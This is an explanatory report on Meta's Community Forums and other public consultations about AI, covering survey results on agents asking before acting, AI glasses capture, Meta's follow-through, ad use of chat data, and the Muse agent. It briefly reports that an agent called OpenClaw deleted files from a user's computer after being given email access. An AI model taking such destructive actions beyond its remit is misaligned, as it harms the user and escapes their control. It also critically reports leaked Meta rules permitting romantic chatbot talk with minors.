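The Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* reports that about eight in ten of more than 1,000 respondents preferred AI systems that ask before acting in high-stakes situations, even if this makes them slower. Examples of such situations were handling money, suggesting medical actions and organising family logistics. Among people who use AI daily at work, 94% wanted a human to step in when it makes a mistake. Three-quarters of respondents considered automatic refunds for AI's financial mistakes very important.

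These figures support the forum's main finding. The question about asking first is a good one because it mentions a drawback, and people often agree to a safeguard when it appears to have none. But the survey is only partly independent evidence because, although its respondents were different people, the two projects shared an organiser and developed their questions together. Survey respondents also did not go through the forum's process of learning and discussion, so the results cannot show whether deliberation strengthens or weakens the wish for approval.

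The sample may also not have been typical of the wider public. The Collective Intelligence Project reports that a majority of respondents used AI daily for work or personal tasks, including 53% of those aged 18 to 35 and 42% of older people. If these figures all refer to the same question, almost three-quarters of the respondents must have been 35 or younger. The organisation does not explain in its summary how it recruited them.

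Respondents did not want to leave all the checking to users. Nearly half favoured stricter rules for AI than for ordinary apps, and most held the companies that build AI primarily accountable for it. Requiring the user's final approval could conflict with holding companies accountable, because a company might argue that the user accepted responsibility by clicking "approve".

### AI glasses

Meta, which sells AI glasses, held its own forum on wearable devices in the same month and two countries. The forum covered privacy as well as what users want, because glasses with a camera and an AI assistant can record people without their consent. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Deliberative Democracy Lab Releases Findings on Public Attitudes Toward AI Wearables* reports 550 participants, 300 from the United States and 250 from India. The detailed American report lists 319 Americans, so the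 national figures in the announcement are probably rounded.

That report gives full results for three proposals about when the glasses should process what is around the user and capture it.

| Proposal | In favour | Opposed | Average rating (0–10) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The glasses always process my surroundings and decide on their own when to capture | 18.2% → 16.0% | 54.7% → 72.7% | 3.12 → 2.35 |
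| The glasses work out what to capture, but interrupt me to ask permission | 41.3% → 46.0% | 29.4% → 32.9% | 5.57 → 5.61 |
| I control when the AI processes my surroundings, and it captures only when I tell it to | 72.5% → 85.5% | 8.5% → 3.4% | 7.95 → 8.59 |

Among Americans, 85.5% wanted to start each capture themselves, while fewer than half favoured glasses that ask permission before capturing. This is consistent with the Collective Intelligence Project's finding that most people prefer AI that asks first, because the project's survey compared asking with acting alone, whereas the glasses forum also offered an option in which the AI waits for instructions. People may also find frequent requests from glasses more annoying than requests from an agent that handles an occasional payment.

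In the discussions, some participants who opposed automatic capture thought it could be useful in emergencies, or for people with disabilities who need the glasses to interpret their surroundings without constant requests for permission. When Stanford asked about a future ten years away in which AI glasses are common, participants ranked the options in the same order, and 82.6% still wanted full control by the end.

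Participants also rated possible rule-makers for three settings. The table shows the percentage of Americans in favour before and after the forum.

| Who should decide how people use AI glasses? | In public | At work or school | In private |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People themselves, following social norms | 59.2 → 67.9 | 46.6 → 49.4 | 70.3 → 83.5 |
| The workplace or school | – | 62.7 → 80.4 | – |
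| Companies | 22.7 → 23.9 | 23.0 → 34.1 | 15.2 → 15.2 |
| Governments | 31.6 → 38.9 | 30.4 → 36.0 | 14.9 → 15.2 |
| The AI assistant | 21.5 → 19.6 | 16.0 → 18.7 | 15.5 → 16.0 |
| There should be no rules | 35.8 → 24.3 | 26.8 → 17.4 | 46.8 → 45.4 |

The largest shift was towards letting workplaces and schools set their own rules. Many participants worried about students cheating and about privacy at work. In public places, most Americans wanted people to decide for themselves, but 64.5% opposed having no rules, and neither companies nor governments won majority support as the rule-maker. These answers seem to conflict, but participants may have been thinking of social norms, or of existing laws that punish misuse after it happens. Indian participants slightly preferred governments to set the rules in public places and also saw a significant role for them in workplaces and schools. The announcement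 gives no percentages for India.

None of the proposals gave a say to the people whom the glasses might record. The three on capture concern what "I", the wearer, should control, though several participants raised the interests of bystanders. The strong support for user control therefore shows that people do not want the device to decide for them, but not that they would be happy for other wearers to record them whenever they like.

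Stanford surveyed a control group and found that it resembled the participants before the event on all but two proposals. But the American report does not subtract the control group's change from the participants' change, so its figures are not estimates of the effect of deliberation. Much of the published material from earlier forums has the same limitation.

Stanford's announcement also mentions a preference for culturally tailored wearables and broad support for AI agents that respond to emotional cues. The American report has no results on either, so the published evidence for these findings is much weaker than for those on user control.

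### A chatbot for the briefing materials

Before the glasses forum, participants could ask questions of a chatbot that Stanford had loaded only with the briefing materials. It did not answer questions unrelated to them. Among American participants, 56.5% used it. A chatbot could help people who would not read a long document, but it could also introduce errors or emphasise one side of an argument, which is a particular risk when the forum is about AI.

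Knowledge improved on some questions. The share of Americans who could identify a correct description of "frontier AI", meaning the most advanced systems, rose from 51.2% to 78.7%. The share who knew that a chatbot hallucination is a false or nonsensical answer rose from 38.4% to 55.0%. But the share who could say what kind of data language models use barely changed, from 12.0% to 13.4%. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab does not compare people who used the chatbot with those who did not, so the chatbot's contribution is unknown.

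Gelauff and colleagues disclose that from February 2025 to February 2026 the platform also failed to display the prompts that encourage people to speak, although it logged them as shown. Both November forums took place in that period. Stanford's report on the glasses forum nevertheless describes these prompts as part of the process. More than 90% of American participants agreed that the platform gave everyone an opportunity to take part, but quiet members received less encouragement to speak than the organisers intended.

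### The forum announced for 2026

When Stanford released the industry-wide results, Siu said that more companies, which she did not name, would join a second forum with a broader agenda "later this year". There appears to be no public record that this 2026 forum took place. Meta's list of forums did not include it in June 2026. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Understanding AI Adoption*, a page for an invitation-only symposium on 27 July, lists only the 2025 industry-wide forum.

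Stanford FSI's *Information Technology*, a page from the lab's parent institute, advertises a seminar by Siu on a "recently completed" 2026 forum. Despite the 2026 date, the notice almost certainly refers to the first forum, because it links to the November 2025 results and names the same six companies.

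## What Meta did with the results, compared with other public consultations on AI

On its website, Meta has described the effects of its forums, but some of its claims are much easier to check than others. It credits the metaverse forum with a named product feature and the 2023 forum with influencing some broad design choices. For the later forums, it has mostly summarised what participants thought. The table shows what Meta claimed on its forum pages between March and June 2026.

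| Forum | What Meta credits to it | Type of claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Metaverse, 2022 | Mute assist | Named change |
| Chatbots, 2023 | User notifications, the approach to memory, a more neutral default style | Stated influence |
| AI agents, 2024 | No product change | Summary of findings |
| AI agents, 2025 | No product change | Summary of findings |
| AI wearables, 2025 | Briefings for product teams | Summary of findings |

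Meta says the metaverse forum "played a direct role" in its decision to offer mute assist, a speech-detection tool, to people who build virtual worlds on Horizon. This is the company's most specific claim, but the tool is an odd match for the forum because it works in public worlds, while the forum concentrated on members-only spaces, and none of the main proposals Stanford reported resembles it. Meta does not explain how the results reached the people who made the decision, or whether they were already planning the tool.

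Meta's *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI* makes broader claims. The company writes that the results guided features such as user notifications, informed its strategy on what chatbots should remember, and helped a team of design and product experts choose a more neutral default style for AI agents. All three fit what participants wanted. But Meta gives no dates and doesn't mention any option it dropped because of the forum, so outsiders can't tell whether the results changed a decision or supported one Meta would have made anyway.

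Meta also reports an "overwhelming consensus" that chatbots should use past conversations as long as users know about it. Like Broxmeyer's summary, this leaves out users' ability to delete their history, a condition that attracted more support.

Meta concludes from the 2024 forum that the public in the five countries broadly supports personalised AI. It names no resulting change, though it last updated the page 17 months after the event. Meta's account of the 2025 agents forum names none either. Meta's *2025 Community Forum on Wearables* adds that the product teams receive briefings on the results. This goes further than a summary, but the teams can still leave their products unchanged.

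The 2022 climate pilot shows why a match between a result and a later policy is weak evidence of influence. Participants preferred adding information to misleading posts over reducing their spread. In 2025 Meta launched Community Notes in the United States, letting users add context to such posts without removing them or reducing their spread. Meta's *Human rights report* explains the choice in terms of freedom of expression and does not connect it with the pilot. If Meta had said the pilot influenced this choice, the claim would have looked convincing.

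### The promises of April 2025

When the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab released the 2024 results in April 2025, it acknowledged that people wanted to know more about what happened after a forum. It said Meta would publish updates throughout the year on how it was using the results, and Stanford would hold calls with participants from every forum since 2022 to tell them about the findings and Meta's response. Meta would also support a group of independent researchers studying the forum data, who would present their work at an academic conference later that year.

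Meta has partly kept the first promise. It updated its forum pages in 2026 and describes the 2023 forum's influence at some length, but it has not named any effect of the 2024 forum, whose results were published with the promise. Researchers have published studies using forum data, including Kim, Dale and Tsoir's work on trust, but it is unclear whether these researchers were in the group Meta said it would support. Meta's forum pages do not mention the calls or the conference, though both may have taken place, especially the calls, which were Stanford's responsibility.

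### Memory and advertising

In January 2025 Meta announced that its assistant, Meta AI, would remember details from one-to-one chats and that users could delete these memories. This is close to what participants preferred in 2023. But OpenAI had begun testing memory with similar controls in ChatGPT in February 2024, so a company could arrive at a similar design without a Community Forum.

Meta's next major decision about chat data gave users less control. Meta (2025) announced in October that it would use people's conversations with its AI features to personalise the posts and ads on its apps. Somebody who chatted about hiking might see ads for boots. Meta began notifying users on 7 October, and the change took effect on 16 December. Users could not opt out, and Fortune (2025) reported that the only way to keep chats from influencing ads was to stop using Meta AI. *Instagram begins use of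 AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* (Naidu, 2025) recorded the matching change to Instagram's privacy policy on the day it took effect.

Meta replied to such concerns by pointing to existing controls that let people adjust the ads and posts they see. It also said it would not use conversations about topics such as religion, health or politics to show ads, but did not promise the same for recommended posts. Christy Harris, a privacy policy manager at Meta, described the chats as simply "another piece of the input" for personalisation.

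None of the forum results described above concerns advertising, so the decision does not contradict a specific vote. Participants considered whether a chatbot could use past conversations to improve the user's experience, which most people would not take to include advertising. They were also much more willing to accept personalisation based on online activity if the user gave permission. Meta gave notice of the advertising change but did not ask for permission.

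*Meta to use AI chats to personalize content and ads from December* (Wang, 2025) reports that the initial rollout excluded the European Union, the UK and South Korea. It therefore did not at first affect users in Germany and Spain, two of the four countries in the 2023 forum. The forum is unlikely to be the reason, because the UK and South Korea were not part of it. Privacy law is a more plausible explanation.

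### Romantic chatbots and minors

In August 2025 Reuters published details of an internal Meta document, more than 200 pages long, that set out what the company's chatbots could say. The main report, reproduced in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*, was among the articles that later won a Pulitzer Prize. Meta's rules allowed chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". Its legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the document, as had its chief ethicist. A second Reuters story, carried by RNZ (2025), included an example of role play the rules permitted with a minor: "I take your hand, guiding you to the bed".

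Meta confirmed that the document was authentic and said it had removed these passages after Reuters asked about them. Its spokesman Andy Stone called them "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and said such conversations should never have been allowed. He admitted that the company had enforced its ban on such conversations inconsistently. Meta had not revised some other passages Reuters flagged, and it declined to share the revised document.

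The published proposals on romance from the 2023 forum referred to "users" without distinguishing adults from children, so the forum gave Meta no direct guidance on minors. But Meta writes that participants stressed the needs of vulnerable users and that this has informed its product strategy. Nearly two years after the forum, its written rules still permitted chatbots to flirt with children. Meta didn't need a public consultation to know this was wrong. Its claim about product strategy may refer to later changes, since Meta updated the page containing it in March 2026, but the company doesn't identify any.

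Meta announced parental controls for its AI products in October 2025 and stopped teenagers from using its AI characters in January 2026. According to Fortune (2026), the company was pushed into these steps. The press had a clearer effect here than any forum has had. After Reuters asked about particular rules, Meta deleted them within the month.

### The Muse agent

Meta launched Muse, a personal AI agent that can send emails, book travel and buy things, in the United States in September 2026. ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026) reported that it is for people aged 18 and over. Meta (2026) writes that Muse asks the user before sensitive actions such as purchases. It also shows users a full record of what it has done and plans to do, and users can tell it to forget specific things.

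Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) explains that Muse can go ahead with lower-risk tasks that the user has already authorised. Meta's executives worried that people who had to approve every small step would start approving requests without thinking. Muse's design closely matches the views of participants in the November 2025 agents forum, who drew a similar line between low-risk and high-risk tasks and were more open to risky uses if the user had to give final approval.

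Meta did not mention the forum in its launch announcement, and it had other reasons to require approval. Summer Yue, who works at Meta, had publicly described how an agent called OpenClaw deleted files from her computer after she gave it access to her email. Any company whose agent can spend its users' money also risks angering them if the agent doesn't ask first.

Muse doesn't handle memory the way participants in 2024 preferred, which was to actively choose what an agent remembers. Meta describes Muse as remembering what matters to a person, who can then tell it to forget. Similarly, Meta can use what people ask Muse, including to train its models, unless they opt out. The 2024 participants came from outside the United States, so American users may feel differently, but Meta has not explained why it chose these defaults.

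Meta sends conversations with Meta AI to its advertising systems, but not conversations with Muse. It made these two choices less than a year apart. Commercial reasons could explain the difference without any influence from the forums. An agent that reads a person's email handles more sensitive data, and people may not sign up for one that supplies data for advertising.

The assurances did not satisfy everyone. ABC News' *What to know about Meta's Muse AI agent* (2026) quotes the cybersecurity consultant Tate Jarrow as saying he would not trust Meta with so much access to personal information. In response to privacy concerns, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that Muse cannot read the passwords and card details it uses, and promised a more secure version whose contents even Meta could not see.

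### AI glasses

After Meta unveiled a range of own-brand glasses, its technology chief Andrew Bosworth told reporters that society needed time for "social learning", as it had with camera phones. He said the company tried to be open about what the glasses can do and to make bystanders comfortable. Gizmodo's *Meta Thinks ‘Social Learning’ Can Fix Smart Glasses’ Privacy Problems* notes that Meta announced no new protection against people who disable the recording light, and no optional camera cover.

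Bosworth's position partly matches the results of the wearables forum, where most American participants wanted people to follow social norms in public places but opposed having no rules. Meta's planned AI service may conflict with the results more clearly. Fortune reported in August 2026 that the service could collect "continuous audio" and take photos "every few seconds" through Meta's glasses. Most American participants opposed glasses that always process their surroundings and automatically select what to capture, though they might object less if wearers had to switch the service on.

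### How other consultations compare

Meta's older experiment in outside decision-making, the Oversight Board, was founded in 2020 and reviews disputes over what Meta removes from its platforms. Other AI companies have also consulted the public. In 2023, Anthropic asked Americans to help write principles for a chatbot in a project called Collective Constitutional AI. The same year, OpenAI paid ten outside teams to develop ways of consulting the public through its Democratic Inputs to AI programme, and in 2025 it ran its own "collective alignment" survey.

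| Consultation | Who sets the agenda | Who takes part | What comes out | What the company must do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Community Forums | Meta and Stanford; several companies in the industry-wide forum | Samples of the public | Ratings of prepared proposals | Nothing specific |
| Oversight Board | The Board, choosing among appeals and requests from Meta | Appointed experts | Rulings and policy recommendations | Obey rulings unless they break the law; respond to recommendations |
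| Collective Constitutional AI | Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, with statements added by participants | About 1,000 American adults | Principles for training a model | Nothing specific |
| Democratic Inputs to AI | Ten funded teams, within a theme set by OpenAI | Varied by project | Trial methods and draft policies | Nothing specific |
| Collective alignment | OpenAI | Over 1,000 people from several countries | Rankings of chatbot answers | Nothing specific |

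Only the Oversight Board can overrule Meta, and its binding rulings cover individual decisions about content, not the design of AI products. Meta can reject its broader recommendations, as it did when the Board wanted it to suspend the account of Hun Sen, then Cambodia's prime minister, who had threatened opponents with violence. Still, the public can follow what happens to a recommendation. Meta's human rights report, for example, describes how the Board's advice led the company to tell users more when it restricts their posts because a government reported them. The same document covers the Community Forums in one sentence, which credits them and other consultations with informing Meta's work on AI.

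Anthropic's exercise gave participants more influence over the wording, because they voted on short statements about how a chatbot should behave and could submit their own. Anthropic turned the popular statements into a "constitution", a list of principles that a model uses to judge its own answers during training. It then trained an experimental model on this list and compared it with one trained on the company's own principles. The public's model showed less social bias and was about as capable. Meta has not tested how any of its forum results would affect a model. Anthropic did not adopt the public's constitution as a whole in its public product, but it later added one principle from the project, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

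Some of the projects that OpenAI funded gave participants more say over the agenda than Meta did. *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* (Lazar and Manuali, 2024) describes one of them, Recursive Public, in which participants proposed and voted on priorities for AI policy, then discussed one in depth. OpenAI said the experiments would not bind it. Its 2025 survey had a more direct effect. The company compared participants' rankings of chatbot answers with its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, then changed some passages and explained why it left others unchanged.

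An outside organisation can also set the agenda and run the consultation itself, but this does not oblige companies to act on the results. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* reports that more than 10,000 people in over 70 countries took part in its Global Dialogues in 2025. It lists Meta among the partners that used the results to test their assumptions and decide what to evaluate, but does not identify anything that Meta changed.

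### Control of the questions

Meta's generative AI and governance teams worked with Stanford to choose the topics for the 2023 forum. Canning Malkin, a researcher who studies citizens' assemblies, told Democracy Technologies that organisers limit what a deliberation can achieve before they recruit any participants. She was describing governments, but the point applies at least as strongly to a company consulting people about its own products.

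Meta requires forum topics to be significant, difficult and broad, and explains that "broad" means affecting a whole area of governance rather than a single product. A reasonable argument for this is that products change quickly, while a general principle may stay useful for years. But the breadth requirement steers the forums away from decisions such as whether Meta AI chats should influence ads. It also makes the results hard to enforce, since many different products can be consistent with a general preference for transparency and control.

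The 2023 participants had no agreement with Meta about what would happen to their answers, and some were unsure why the company was consulting them. Governments usually promise participants in a deliberation only to consider their recommendations, but voters, unlike Meta's users, can punish a government that ignores them at the next election. Kris Rose, then Meta's head of governance insights, agreed it was fair to ask how the company would show its commitment.

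### Is advisory input worth having?

Critics use "democracy-washing" to describe projects that appear democratic but don't change who holds power. Lazar and Manuali mention this charge against company-funded work on AI and democracy, but set it aside to judge the projects on their merits. In Meta's case, the argument is that the company chooses the questions, publicises the answers it likes and remains free to ignore the rest. Meta's reference to an "overwhelming consensus" on memory and its decision to use AI chats for advertising without asking permission both support this view.

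However, if Meta had held the forums purely for publicity, it probably would not have let Stanford publish detailed results that Meta's critics can use. Much of the comparison in this section depends on those results. If Meta had relied on private market research, outsiders could not have shown that its advertising policy is hard to reconcile with what people said about permission.

There are also good reasons not to make the results binding. Participants came from a few countries and had chosen to take part. Some of their answers also conflicted, such as those on romantic uses of chatbots, so a company could not follow all of them.

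Meta could make the forums more accountable while still making its own decisions. Before a forum, it could name the decisions that the results will inform and set a date for its response. Afterwards, it could state which proposals it accepts, which it rejects and why. OpenAI did something similar after its 2025 survey, and Meta already responds publicly to the Oversight Board's recommendations.
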